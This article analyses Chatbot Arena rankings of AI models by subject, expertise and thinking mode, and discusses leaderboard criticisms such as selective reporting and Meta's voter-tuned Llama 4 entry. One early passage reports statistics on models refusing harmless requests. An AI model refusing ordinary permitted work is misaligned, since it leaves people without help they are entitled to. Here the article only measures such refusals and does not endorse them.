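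The poll is weak evidence because it had only five prompts and one answer from each model to each prompt. Thousands of votes on one pair of poems can show which poem the voters preferred, but the same model might have written a better one on another attempt. If two models were equally likely to win each prompt, a given model would lose at least four of the five about 19% of the time. A model with a 56.8% chance of writing the more popular answer, which is OpenAI's creative figure, would still lose that many about 11% of the time. The voters were people who happened to see Karpathy's posts, and he had picked prompts to suit his own interests. He later wrote that he feared such informal checks were misleading because of small samples and confirmation bias.

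Other early impressions were just as mixed. In Every's *GPT-4.5 Won't Blow Your Mind. It Might Befriend It Instead*, a tester found GPT-4.5 no major improvement on GPT-4o, but less rigid and less likely to refuse requests. OpenAI's own tests did not show fewer refusals. GPT-4.5 complied with harmless requests as often as GPT-4o on one set (71%) and less often on another (85% against 89%). Much of the criticism concerned the price. Developers paid $150 per million output tokens, fifteen times the price of GPT-4o, according to Willison, who also found the model slow.

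### Standing on Arena

GPT-4.5 did much better with Arena's voters than in Karpathy's poll. Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena* reports that the model debuted in early March 2025 in first place for creative writing, mathematics, coding, hard prompts, instruction following, longer queries and multi-turn conversations. It also led the ranking that controls for style, so longer or more heavily formatted answers probably do not explain its success.

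Those first places are less impressive than they look. Sharma (2025), in *GPT 4.5 Becomes #1 on Chatbot Arena!*, reports just over 3,200 votes across all categories. If creative writing made up about a sixth of them, as it does now, about 530 votes were for creative prompts, which gives a margin of error of roughly 30 points either way. At the time, Arena published only a model's best possible rank, so "first" meant only that no other model was clearly better. GPT-4.5 shared first place with xAI's Grok 3 in five of the seven categories and had a clear lead only in multi-turn conversations.

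GPT-4.5 debuted on Arena at or near the top in both mathematics and writing, so the results do not divide simply into reasoning models winning at mathematics and other models winning at writing. A few days earlier, OpenAI had published an AIME score for GPT-4.5 that was less than half of o3-mini's. Arena users write their own questions, and many of their mathematics questions are far easier than AIME problems. When both models answer correctly, a clearer explanation can decide the vote.

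By late March, the updated GPT-4o had passed GPT-4.5 to take second place, according to Geekflare. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API by July 2025, according to Helicone's schedule, and recommended the cheaper GPT-4.1 instead.

On 22 November 2026, GPT-4.5 ranked 96th of 427 models on Arena's overall board and 71st of 425 in creative writing. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o that had overtaken it ranked 101st overall and 92nd in creative writing. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, a later OpenAI model, ranked 113th overall and 163rd in creative writing, 92 places below GPT-4.5. This gap is the strongest sign on Arena that voters valued something in GPT-4.5's writing that a newer reasoning model lacked.

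The reasoning model o1-preview also ranked higher in creative writing (169th) than overall (188th), so this pattern is not limited to non-reasoning models. GPT-4.5 has probably been compared directly with few of the models released since its withdrawal, so its rank relative to them depends heavily on indirect comparisons through other models.

Arena has since found that GPT-4.5 has a negative expert advantage, meaning it scores worse on expert prompts than on general ones. This is compatible with its 63.2% win rate on professional queries, because OpenAI's testers compared it only with GPT-4o, while Arena's score depends on how GPT-4.5 does against all the other models on Arena, including reasoning models.

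## Arena rankings by subject

OpenAI chose the prompts and collected the ratings for its own preference tests. On Arena, anyone can write a prompt and vote on the answers, and the site publishes separate rankings by subject. These rankings partly contradict OpenAI's 2024 result, because Arena's voters rate o1-preview above the May 2024 version of GPT-4o in creative writing as well as in mathematics. But several of OpenAI's later reasoning models rank far lower in creative writing than in mathematics.

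### Voters and prompts

By January 2024 Arena had collected over 240,000 votes from about 90,000 visitors, in more than 100 languages. LMArena found that slightly more than half of the prompts in its mid-2025 data were in English. The share of hard prompts rises during the school year, and Arena suspects homework is the reason, so many users may be students.

Some people vote far more than others, and all their votes count towards the scores. Since May 2025, a visitor who has voted can ask a follow-up question, which goes to two newly drawn models, and vote again. About 70% of the votes in LMArena's data were the first in their session, but the longest session had 118 votes.

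Arena also discards some votes. According to its changelog, it caps the number of votes it keeps on the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of the total. It drops conversations in which the visitor tries to identify the model, which removes less than 4%. In September 2025 it began removing votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. These filters reduce noise, but they do not make Arena's voters representative of chatbot users.

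### What the categories include

According to LMArena, coding made up 26% of new prompts in mid-2025, instruction following 21%, multi-turn conversations 18%, creative writing 12% and mathematics 7%. Mathematics is still the smallest of these subjects. On 22 November 2026, Arena's mathematics leaderboard had 726,401 votes, about 8% as many as the overall leaderboard.

The instruction-following category is for prompts with precise demands, such as a request for three paragraphs about dogs with exactly five adjectives in each. A prompt as general as "Write about dogs" does not qualify. The multi-turn category includes any conversation with more than one turn, on any subject. A long exchange about a sonnet can therefore count as creative writing, instruction following and multi-turn at once.

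The program that identifies coding conversations looks for code in the answers as well as the prompt, so a model that replies with code can help put a conversation in the coding category. In October 2025, Arena removed prompts that only looked like code, such as text with formatting marks, and applied the new rule to old votes too. Coding scores published before and after that date therefore cover somewhat different prompts.

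Arena measured how similar its subject rankings were using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The rankings for coding, mathematics and hard prompts resembled each other more than they resembled the one for creative writing, but all the correlations were fairly high. A model that does well on one subject usually does well on the others, and any effect of reasoning on particular subjects is a departure from that tendency.

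Multi-turn results need separate treatment because both new models in a follow-up round receive the previous round's winning answer as part of the conversation, so they usually continue from text that another model wrote. LMArena found that o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models, did notably worse in these later rounds, while the GPT-4o version from ChatGPT barely changed. The drop was not limited to reasoning models, since GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, also scored lower once LMArena included the later rounds. Google's Gemini 2.5 models lost less ground when the previous answer came from another Gemini model. At least part of the effect therefore seems to come from continuing a different model's answer.

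In late 2026 a Google model led Arena's multi-turn ranking with 1,564 ±25 points from only 605 votes, ahead of another Google model with 1,545 ±12.

### The debut of o1-preview

Arena's first results for o1-preview, in September 2024, could not test OpenAI's findings about writing because Arena had no creative-writing category until October.

The model's strong early results in mathematics and programming came from just under 3,000 votes across all subjects. If 7% of those votes were for mathematics prompts, as in mid-2025, its first mathematics score was based on about 200 votes. That many votes gives an interval of roughly ±45 points on Arena's scale, so the early rank was a rough estimate. Arena has since released the full history of its leaderboards by category, which shows how such scores changed over time.

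When Arena introduced its creative-writing category, it reported that o1-mini won more often on mathematics and hard prompts but struggled with creative writing compared with other models. This matches OpenAI's own test of o1-mini. In the same post, Arena reported that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a non-reasoning model, was exceptionally good at creative writing for its level but weak at coding.

### Six OpenAI models on three boards

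The table gives the ranks of six OpenAI models on three Arena boards as of 22 November 2026. The overall board has 427 models, the mathematics board 410, and the creative-writing board 425. GPT-5 Chat is the non-reasoning version of GPT-5 that OpenAI used in ChatGPT, although Arena's changelog groups it with two reasoning models.

| Model | Type | Overall | Mathematics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
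| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Non-reasoning | 236 | 253 | 203 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 188 | 191 | 169 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 119 | 90 | 149 |
| GPT-5 (High) | Reasoning | 113 | 109 | 163 |
| GPT-5 Chat | Non-reasoning | 126 | 152 | 138 |
| GPT-5.2 (High) | Reasoning | 108 | 74 | 145 |

O1-preview ranks above GPT-4o on all three boards, by 62 places in mathematics and 34 in creative writing. This may mean that o1-preview's advantage is smaller in creative writing, as OpenAI's test would suggest, but differences in rank only roughly reflect differences in score.

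Arena's voters and OpenAI's raters probably judged different versions of GPT-4o, so they may not disagree. OpenAI's raters seem to have seen the ChatGPT version, and Arena's November boards include no 2024 release of it. They do include the March 2025 release, which ranks 92nd in creative writing, far above o1-preview. The two developer versions from May and August 2024 rank 203rd and 216th. If the September 2024 ChatGPT version already wrote better than those two, it could have beaten o1-preview on Arena too.

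The prompts differed too. Correcting the grammar of a cover letter fits OpenAI's editing domain, but Arena would not normally count it as creative writing. Arena's result therefore contradicts a general claim that people prefer GPT-4o to o1-preview for writing, though OpenAI's result could still be right for its own prompts.

OpenAI's later models fit the 2024 pattern better. Of the 15 pairs formed by the six models in the table, 12 are in the same order on the mathematics and creative-writing boards, for a Kendall correlation of 0.6. In the other three pairs, GPT-5 Chat trails a reasoning model in mathematics and leads it in creative writing. For example, it is 43 places behind GPT-5 (High) in mathematics and 25 ahead in creative writing. Such a change in order is better evidence than a fall in rank. But GPT-5 Chat leads GPT-5.2 (High) by only seven places in creative writing, so those two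 may be tied.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, which are not in the table, show the same pattern more clearly. Their version dates are two days apart in April 2025. In mathematics, o3 ranks 90th and GPT-4.1 ranks 202nd, but in creative writing o3 ranks 149th and GPT-4.1 ranks 112th. Of two smaller models from the same week, o4-mini ranks 83 places above GPT-4.1 mini in mathematics but 16 places below it in creative writing.

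Model size does not explain the pattern, at least among OpenAI's models. Its small reasoning models rank much better in mathematics than in creative writing. GPT-5 nano (High), for instance, is 225th in mathematics and 307th in creative writing. Its small non-reasoning models rank better in creative writing. GPT-4.1 nano, for example, is 288th in mathematics and 236th in creative writing.

Yet the pattern does not hold for every reasoning model, or even for every one from OpenAI. GPT-5.1 (High), released between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, ranks 73rd in mathematics and 83rd in creative writing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, ranks 104th in mathematics and 61st in creative writing, and xAI's Grok 4 ranks 125th and 123rd. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranks suggest that training a model to reason does not always make people like its creative writing less. The pattern in o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 more likely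 comes from something in how OpenAI trained them, and reasoning training may be only part of it.

### The current leaders

Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) leads the creative-writing board with 1,525 points, and Gemini 4 Argon (High) is second with 1,521. A 4-point lead means Fable should win about 50.6% of votes between the two, and the lead is well within the margin of error. IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, gives Fable's overall score an interval of ±8 from 5,842 votes. If a sixth of those votes were for creative writing, the interval on that board would be about ±20.

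Thirteen of the top fifteen entries in creative writing carry an effort label of High, xHigh or Max. The other two are Gemini 3 Pro, also a reasoning model, and an unlabeled entry for Claude Opus 4.7. Reasoning models can therefore produce the writing Arena's voters like best, but the rankings do not show that more thinking improves a story, since these models are also among the newest and most capable.

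In mathematics, Gemini 4 Argon (High) leads with 1,537 points, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) and Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh), both at 1,530. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 is tenth with 1,509, 21 points behind Fable 5.1, but it leads Fable 5.1 by 33 points in creative writing. Both are reasoning models from the same company, tested at maximum effort. Their mathematics scores are imprecise, but the 54-point swing between subjects is probably not all chance. People's preferences between two reasoning models can therefore also depend heavily on the subject.

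OpenAI's newest models still do relatively better on technical prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) ranks 14th in mathematics but is outside the top 15 overall and in creative writing.

Claude Opus 4.7 with thinking on led Arena's coding board on 14 May 2026 with 1,563 points. DataLearner's *LMArena Coding Arena 代码能力排行榜* (2026), which republishes Arena's scores, lists it at 1,555 ±9 two weeks later and Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking on at 1,551 ±7. By 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon (High) led Arena's board for software and IT services with 1,549 points, one more than the runner-up. That board sorts prompts by occupation and is not a direct continuation of the coding board. It had over three million votes, a third of the overall total, while the coding board had 1.15 million in May.

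Arena has a separate ranking for web development. When it launched in December 2024, the site ran both models' code and showed the visitor two working web pages side by side (Willison, 2025). A page that fails to load is easier to notice than an error in a code listing. In the last week of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 (xHigh) led this ranking with 1,822 ±15, practically level with Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) at 1,820 ±11, according to IT之家. OpenAI had four of the top ten entries in this ranking but none in the overall top ten.

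### Votes from self-selected users

Critics of Arena argue that its voters favor impressive-looking answers over correct ones. Surge AI, which sells human evaluation and so has a commercial interest in the question, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its examples, the winning answer included a made-up line for Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*.

The 52% is a rate of disagreement, although Surge presents it as an error rate. Reasonable people can prefer different answers, and the options for ties leave more room to disagree. If votes had no connection to quality or taste, every model would have about the same score, but the models on Arena's boards are hundreds of points apart. Arena's founders also reported in early 2024 that its votes were highly consistent with experts' judgments. But models then made more obvious mistakes, and today's voters may find errors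 harder to catch.

Errors that voters miss probably distort Arena's rankings in mathematics and coding more than in creative writing. They hide some of a more accurate model's advantage, whereas someone who asks for a poem needs no expertise to know which one they like. If reasoning models mainly gain accuracy, Arena likely understates their lead in mathematics, and careful judges might find a bigger difference between their leads in mathematics and creative writing than Arena does.

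Arena's boards also differ in who votes. The people who ask for help with calculus homework are not necessarily the people who ask for fan fiction. When a model ranks higher in mathematics than in creative writing, the two groups' different tastes may explain some of the gap, and adjusting for length or formatting does not remove that effect.

### Private testing and selective reporting

*The Leaderboard Illusion* raised a different objection, that some developers could choose which of their scores the public saw. Researchers at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena, led the study with academics from several universities. The study analyzed about two million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased models under aliases shortly before launching Llama 4, or 43 including those on the separate image board. Google had tested 10. Developers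 did not have to publish results for versions they decided not to release.

The problem is a statistical one and does not require anyone to cheat. Suppose a developer tests N equally good versions of a model. Each version's measured score is its true score plus some luck, and the developer releases the version with the highest. For two or more versions,

E[max(ŝ1, …, ŝN)] > E[ŝ1]

where ŝ is a measured score and E is its average over many repetitions. The released model will on average look better than it is, because the developer has selected for luck as well as quality.

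The two sides disagreed about how much this matters. One passage in the study gives the simulated gain as about 100 points from ten versions, while another gives it as about 50 points from twenty. Arena replied that these figures depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the simulated versions varied. It estimated that a developer would gain around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink to nothing as new votes came in.

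Arena's figure is about right if the versions differ only by luck. With 3,000 votes, a model's score on the November 2026 board would have an interval of about ±12 points. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions would be rated about 14 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 12 points too high. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require versions that differ in quality, or far fewer votes per version.

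The Cohere team also tested this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly objected that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference was ordinary noise. But this does not answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the better result benefits from that noise. In a second trial, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. That gap could partly reflect a real difference between the versions, and Arena considers helping developers find their best version a good use of the site.

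Willison was disappointed by Arena's first response, which stressed that Arena publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. He thought this missed the point that developers could test dozens of models, release one, and quietly withdraw the rest. In September 2025 Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag for models it had tested anonymously before release. The tag stays until enough people have voted on the public version. This warns readers that luck may have affected an early score, but it falls short of the study's main recommendation to publish the score of every version tested.

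Selective reporting should have little effect on comparisons between subjects. If a developer chooses the version with the luckiest overall score, that luck raises its mathematics and creative-writing scores by about the same number of points on average. It could raise GPT-5 (High) on both boards, for example, but it would not by itself put the model ahead of GPT-5 Chat in one subject and behind it in the other. The effect could be larger if a developer picked a version for its score in one category.

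Any gain OpenAI got from testing several versions of a model and releasing the top scorer was probably small. Arena said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. That implies three to five for OpenAI. With five equally good versions and 3,000 votes each, the highest-scoring one would gain about 7 points by chance.

Unequal access to Arena's data could affect rankings by subject. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, because their models appeared so often. When the researchers trained a small model on a mix of 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment did not measure human votes. Still, a company that trains on Arena's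 prompts would use almost four coding prompts for each mathematics prompt, so its model might improve more at coding.

The study also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, most of them without notice. Among the older models in the table, o1-preview and the GPT-4o of May 2024 were on the site at the same time, so their relative ranks can draw on direct votes, but comparisons between o1-preview and the models of 2026 depend on long chains of comparisons through other models. The prompts have also changed. The ordinary chats that Arena has counted since May 2026 tend to have longer, harder prompts and more coding, and models that had already left the site were never tested on them.

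### The Llama 4 entry

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick caused the best-known dispute about an Arena score. Meta had entered "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a different version from the one it released in April 2025. Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the experimental version to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the votes, added the released version to the site and changed its policies. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the released version ranked lower because it lacked this tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025).

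In an example from Surge AI, the tuned version was asked what time it was and replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis, but never gave a simple answer. Tuning of this kind probably helps most when neither answer is more correct than the other, as with small talk or a short story. In mathematics, a voter who spots a wrong result has a reason to ignore the presentation. A model tuned to please voters could therefore look better at writing than at mathematics without being a better writer in any other sense.

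The tuned entry does not affect the comparisons above. The public Maverick ranks 260th overall, 242nd in mathematics and 237th in creative writing, so it does not lean strongly towards either subject. But similar tuning could explain some of GPT-5 Chat's lead over GPT-5 (High) in creative writing, since OpenAI built GPT-5 Chat for everyday conversation in ChatGPT. Tuning is a less convincing explanation for GPT-4.1's lead over o3, because OpenAI made GPT-4.1 mainly for software developers.

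## Arena results on expert and occupational prompts

Arena's subject boards mix easy and difficult requests. A vote on a school exercise counts as much towards the mathematics ranking as a vote on a research problem. If a reasoning model does better in mathematics than in creative writing, this could be because of the subject or because people ask harder questions in mathematics. In November 2025, Arena also began sorting prompts by expertise and by occupation, which helps separate these two explanations.

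### How Arena selects expert prompts

LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* uses the language model DeepSeek-V3 to classify prompts by whether their reasoning or knowledge is typical of an expert in the field. The model is not given the answers. Staff tuned its instructions and checked them on a sample of Arena's data. It tags about 5.5% of prompts as expert, whereas Arena's older "hard" category includes about a third.

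About 3.8% of all prompts are both hard and expert, which is roughly seven in ten expert prompts. The other expert prompts are mostly advanced but not technical. One example is a question about which communication failures and biases could have contributed to a rail incident in which a track crew used an ambiguous phrase. A request for Python code to find the first day of the current month is hard by Arena's criteria, but not expert.

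The tag describes the prompt, not the person who wrote it. Another of Arena's expert examples asks for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and its use in game theory, which a student could easily have written. Nobody checks whether the voter can tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, instead took its users' professions from the job titles on their résumés.

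LMArena compared its expert ranking with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that relies on judgments by professionals. Five models appear in both rankings with matching settings, as far as LMArena could tell. LMArena didn't know whether GDPval tested Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking on or off. The two rankings agree on the order of nine of the ten pairs of models if it was on, and seven if it was off. Both put GPT-4o last. This agreement is reassuring about the tags, but it is based on only five models.

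### Occupational categories

LMArena adapted a US Bureau of Labor Statistics list of professions into 23 occupational categories. Gemini 2.5 Flash assigns each prompt to none, one or several of them. The eight largest categories have their own leaderboards. They include software and IT, mathematics, medicine, law and government, and "Writing, Literature, and Language".

Software accounts for about 28% of all prompts, writing for 25% and science for 17%. Among expert prompts, software is still the largest category, but mathematics rises to second and science is third. A model that is good at mathematics can therefore do better on the Expert board than overall, even if the difficulty of prompts doesn't affect its relative performance.

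### What expert advantage measures

Arena's *Studying the Frontier*, published on 4 December 2025, analyses how models' scores change between general and expert prompts. It uses data from 1 December, with style control, for 139 models that scored above 1,300. It classes 42 of them as "thinking" and 97 as "non-thinking". The non-thinking group includes reasoning models with thinking switched off, such as one variant of Claude Opus 4.5.

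Expert advantage is a subtraction:

expert advantage = adjusted expert score − general score

Opus 4.5 without thinking scored 1,545 on expert prompts, 85 points higher than its 1,460 on general prompts. xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1,440 on expert prompts, 25 points lower than its 1,465 on general prompts.

Arena does not define "adjusted", but some adjustment is necessary because the overall level of scores on each board is arbitrary. The average of the two groups' medians, weighted by number of models, is about −2, so Arena probably aligned the boards to give a typical model about the same score on both. A negative figure would then mean that a model does worse relative to the other models on the board when the prompts get harder, not that it answers expert prompts badly.

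The difference between two models' expert advantages is easier to interpret. Write e for a model's expert score and g for its general score:

(eA − gA) − (eB − gB) = (eA − eB) − (gA − gB)

The right-hand side is A's lead over B on expert prompts minus its lead on general prompts. If the adjustment adds the same number to every expert score, that number cancels out.

The median expert advantage was +15 for thinking models and −9 for non-thinking ones. This 24-point gap is the change in a thinking model's lead over a non-thinking one between general and expert prompts, so its effect on votes depends on their general scores. If the two models tie on general prompts, the thinking model would win 53% of the votes on expert prompts. If it led by 100 points on general prompts, its win rate would rise from 64% to 67%, and if it trailed by 100, from 36% to 39%. Arena did not match the two groups of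 models in any way, so the 24-point gap may not apply to any actual pair.

The gap between two individual models can change far more. Grok 4.1 leads Opus 4.5 by 5 points on general prompts but trails it by 105 on expert ones, which raises Opus's expected win rate against Grok from 49% to 65%.

### The exceptions

The Opus 4.5 results are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that thinking increases a model's expert advantage. Without thinking, Opus 4.5 had the highest expert advantage of all 139 models, at +85, while its thinking variant had about +52.

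But this is weak evidence that thinking hurt Opus 4.5. The model was not yet on the Expert board that LMArena published in early November, so it had less than four weeks to collect votes. On that earlier board, the two variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, also fairly new, had intervals of ±26 and ±36 points. On another Arena board from December 2025, a model with 4,689 votes has an interval of ±10, which suggests that ±36 corresponds to only about 360 votes. If the Opus variants had intervals like Sonnet's, the difference between them would have a margin of about ±44 points, and the observed 33-point difference could be chance. The +85 is too large to be entirely chance, but chance probably raised it somewhat, since it is the highest of 139 measurements.

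Two early reasoning models had values below zero. OpenAI's o1-preview had −11, and the two versions of DeepSeek-R1 had between −1 and −6. Among non-reasoning models, GPT-4.5 had −17, the later ChatGPT version of GPT-4o had −18, and other versions of GPT-4o had −29 to −39.

These negative numbers are weaker evidence against reasoning than they look, because most of the pool is newer than o1-preview, and GPT-4o, the model o1-preview was built to improve on, does even worse. Going from general to expert prompts, o1-preview gains 18 to 28 points on those versions of GPT-4o. R1 gains 8 to 18 points on DeepSeek's older V2.5 and V3 models, whose own numbers were −14 to −19. So the early reasoning models gained on their non-reasoning contemporaries by amounts not far from the 24-point gap between the medians.

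### Age, strength and company

Reasoning models first appeared on Arena in September 2024, so the analysis counts every older chat model as non-thinking. Newer models tend to do better on expert prompts regardless of type. Among Anthropic's models, only Claude 3 Opus and the Claude 3.5 models have negative figures, and none of them had a thinking mode. OpenAI's GPT-5 models and its o3 and o4 reasoning models range from +14 to +35, while its GPT-4 family ranges from −13 to −39.

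General strength could produce much of the gap by itself. LMArena found that expert prompts spread the scores out. It drew random samples of general votes, each the size of the expert set, and the top 30 models covered an average range of 56 points, against 84 points on expert prompts. Suppose that expert prompts simply stretch every model's distance from some middle score c by a factor k:

expert advantage = (k − 1) × (g − c)

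With k = 84/56 = 1.5, the typical thinking model's expert advantage would be 24 points larger than the typical non-thinking model's if it scored 48 points higher on *general* prompts. That is a small difference by Arena's standards. In the history Arena released in April 2026, the average score of the top five models rises by almost 500 points in about three years, so 48 points is three or four months of progress.

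The true stretch is probably smaller, since some of the extra spread comes from models changing rank. At k = 1.2, the required difference would be 120 points, or eight to nine months of progress, and a gap that large between these two groups is still quite possible.

But age and strength can't fully explain the differences in expert advantage. Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 have almost the same general score, yet their expert advantages differ by 110 points. Grok 4.1 is also newer than xAI's reasoning models Grok 4 (+22) and Grok 3 Mini at high effort (+37).

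Six large developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek) made 39 of the 42 thinking models but only 60 of the 97 non-thinking ones. Comparing the overall medians therefore also partly compares large developers' thinking models with other companies' non-thinking models.

Comparing models from the same company removes that problem, and Arena still finds the gap at most companies. Google's thinking models average +16 and its non-thinking models average −29. For xAI, the averages are +14 and −23, though the second covers only three models. Anthropic's are +35 and +16, a gap of 19 points.

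Gemma, Google's family of small open models, averages −48 and accounts for a good deal of Google's 45-point gap. If five of Google's eleven non-thinking entries were Gemma models, the other six would average about −13, and excluding Gemma would shrink the gap to 29 points. Part of Anthropic's smaller gap must come from its oldest models, which are all non-thinking.

Comparing models from the same company and generation is better still, so the table shows five OpenAI models from 2025. For the balanced score, LMArena weighted the eight largest occupational fields equally, so a model cannot rank first just by being good at the most popular one. Both columns come from the November 2025 launch post.

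| Model | Type | Balanced score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Reasoning | 1,441 | 1,444 ±12 |
| GPT-5 (High) | Reasoning | 1,440 | 1,461 ±17 |
| GPT-4.5 | Non-reasoning | 1,438 | 1,425 ±24 |
| GPT-4o (ChatGPT, March 2025) | Non-reasoning | 1,436 | Outside the top 30 (1,423 or less) |
| GPT-5 Chat | Non-reasoning | 1,426 | 1,442 ±17 |

The first four models are within five points of each other on the balanced ranking. On expert prompts, the two reasoning models each lead both non-reasoning models by at least 19 points. GPT-5 (High) extends its lead over GPT-4.5 from 2 points to 36, more than the margin of error. GPT-4.5 is about half a year older than GPT-5, but o3 and the March version of GPT-4o are only weeks apart, and o3's lead over GPT-4o still grows from 5 points to at least 21. General strength cannot explain these changes, and age cannot explain the change for o3.

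GPT-5 Chat does not fit the pattern. It trails GPT-5 (High) by 14 points on the balanced ranking and 19 on expert prompts, so the reasoning model gains only five points. GPT-5 Chat also overtakes GPT-4.5 on expert prompts, which suggests that newer training data or post-training helped there even when the model answered directly. The margin of error on the comparison between the two GPT-5 models is about ±24 points, so the real gain could be zero or as large as the gap between Arena's medians.

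Some of the 24 points probably come from reasoning, but the figure is a poor estimate of reasoning's effect. A proper test would predict each model's expert advantage from its general score, release date and company, then measure how much the thinking label adds to the prediction. Arena's published leaderboard history should make this possible.

### Difficulty or subject

Expert prompts are harder than average, and more of them are mathematical. Either difference could explain a gain for reasoning models on these prompts. Software prompts can help separate the two explanations because software is technical but not mathematical. If reasoning models do better on any technical subject, they should also gain on software prompts.

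The four OpenAI reasoning models in the table gain much less. The table shows how many places each ranked above a non-reasoning counterpart on the boards that Arena published on 22 November 2026. A minus sign means the reasoning model ranked lower.

| Pair | Mathematics | Software and IT | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and GPT-4o (May 2024) | 62 | 44 | 34 |
| o3 and GPT-4.1 | 112 | 20 | −37 |
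| o4-mini and GPT-4.1 mini | 83 | 4 | −16 |
| GPT-5 (High) and GPT-5 Chat | 43 | 3 | −25 |

Software lies between mathematics and creative writing for every pair, but much closer to creative writing for the three newer pairs. A lead of three or four places is practically a tie. Places are a rough measure, but a drop from 112 to 20 is too big to dismiss.

One plausible reason is that "Software and IT Services" covers a lot of work with no single correct result. In the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Arena staff member Gostev (2026) gives the example of an expert software prompt that asks for a detailed game design document, which a program cannot check the way it can check a sum.

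Creative writing is also narrower than the occupational field of writing, literature and language, which covers about a quarter of all prompts. When LMArena launched the occupational boards, it named Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, as excelling in that field. In medicine, it named both GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, and o3, a reasoning model. The current leaders do not divide by subject either, since 12 of the top 15 entries in software are labeled high or maximum effort, about as many as in creative writing.

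Gostev measured how often voters marked both answers as bad on about 40,000 expert prompts, using votes between models in Arena's top 25. Comparing fields within expert prompts helps separate the effect of subject from that of difficulty. On quantitative subjects such as mathematics and physics, the share of "both bad" votes was high in late 2024 and early 2025, then fell sharply. It fell less in medicine, finance and law. For expert software prompts, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026.

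All of these prompts passed the same test of expertise, yet voters' satisfaction improved at different rates across subjects, so subject matters even among hard questions. Together with the software results, this suggests that subject predicts where reasoning models gain better than difficulty does, provided that "subject" means closeness to mathematics rather than to technical work in general. Gostev suggests that developers may have put less training into medicine, finance and law.

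However, Gostev's figures track the best models of each period without separating reasoning models from the rest. They show that voters became happier with answers in quantitative subjects as reasoning models spread, but they don't establish whether reasoning models were the cause. Gostev also warns that people now ask for more than they did two years ago, which could hide progress in some fields more than in others.

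## The same model with thinking on and off

Arena lists some models twice, once with thinking on and once with it off. In most of these pairs, both entries use the same weights, so they share the same knowledge and training in style. This makes the pairs the best-controlled public test of whether people prefer answers written after thinking. On Arena's boards of 22 November 2026, the thinking variant ranks higher in mathematics in 13 of 15 pairs. In creative writing, it ranks higher in only 9 of 16, though Claude models usually do slightly better with thinking on.

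### What a pair measures

Comparing the same model with thinking on and off removes the differences in age, size and developer that complicate other comparisons. If both variants are on Arena at the same time, their voters and opponents are also similar. By mid-October 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had 65,192 votes with thinking on and 66,315 with it off, according to a copy of Arena's weekly tables that IT之家 (2026) published.

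A pair still cannot measure the effect of reasoning training, which both variants have had. Suppose a developer gives an ordinary chat model reasoning training and then lets it think before answering. For any one type of prompt,

total change in score = effect of the training + effect of thinking

and the pair measures only the last term. If the training cost the model 30 points on personal letters and thinking won back 7, the pair would show a 7-point gain, even though people liked the original model's letters better. OpenAI's 2024 comparison of o1-preview with GPT-4o measured both terms together, so a pair can neither confirm nor refute its result.

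With thinking off, the model can still reason in its visible answer. Given a hard integral, it may write out every step before the result, and reasoning training may have made it better at this. The comparison is then between hidden and visible reasoning, so it probably understates how much reasoning helps in mathematics. This is less of a problem for poems, since few people want to read a rough draft in the reply.

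The amount of thinking also varies widely. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral dilemmas to five models with thinking on and off. At a light setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 thinking tokens per answer, of a possible 1,024. DeepSeek-V3.1 used 912. Thinking changed Sonnet's majority verdict on 1% of the dilemmas and DeepSeek's on 8%. This suggests one reason why Arena votes might barely change, which is that the model may give much the same answer either way on many prompts. However, Arena's visitors ask about other things, and its Claude entries run at higher settings.

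### Which pairs share weights

Anthropic's developer guide *Adaptive thinking* is good evidence that Claude is the same model with thinking on or off, since a setting in each request controls thinking and the model's name stays the same. Thinking is off by default in Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. When it is on, effort defaults to high, and at that level both models almost always think.

Arena's unlabelled entries for these two models are therefore almost certainly the thinking-off variants. Arena now labels the other Opus 4.7 entry "High", but in May it still called that entry "claude-opus-4-7-thinking". Older Claude models think only when given a thinking budget, which is a maximum number of tokens. Arena's labels list this budget as 16K or 32K.

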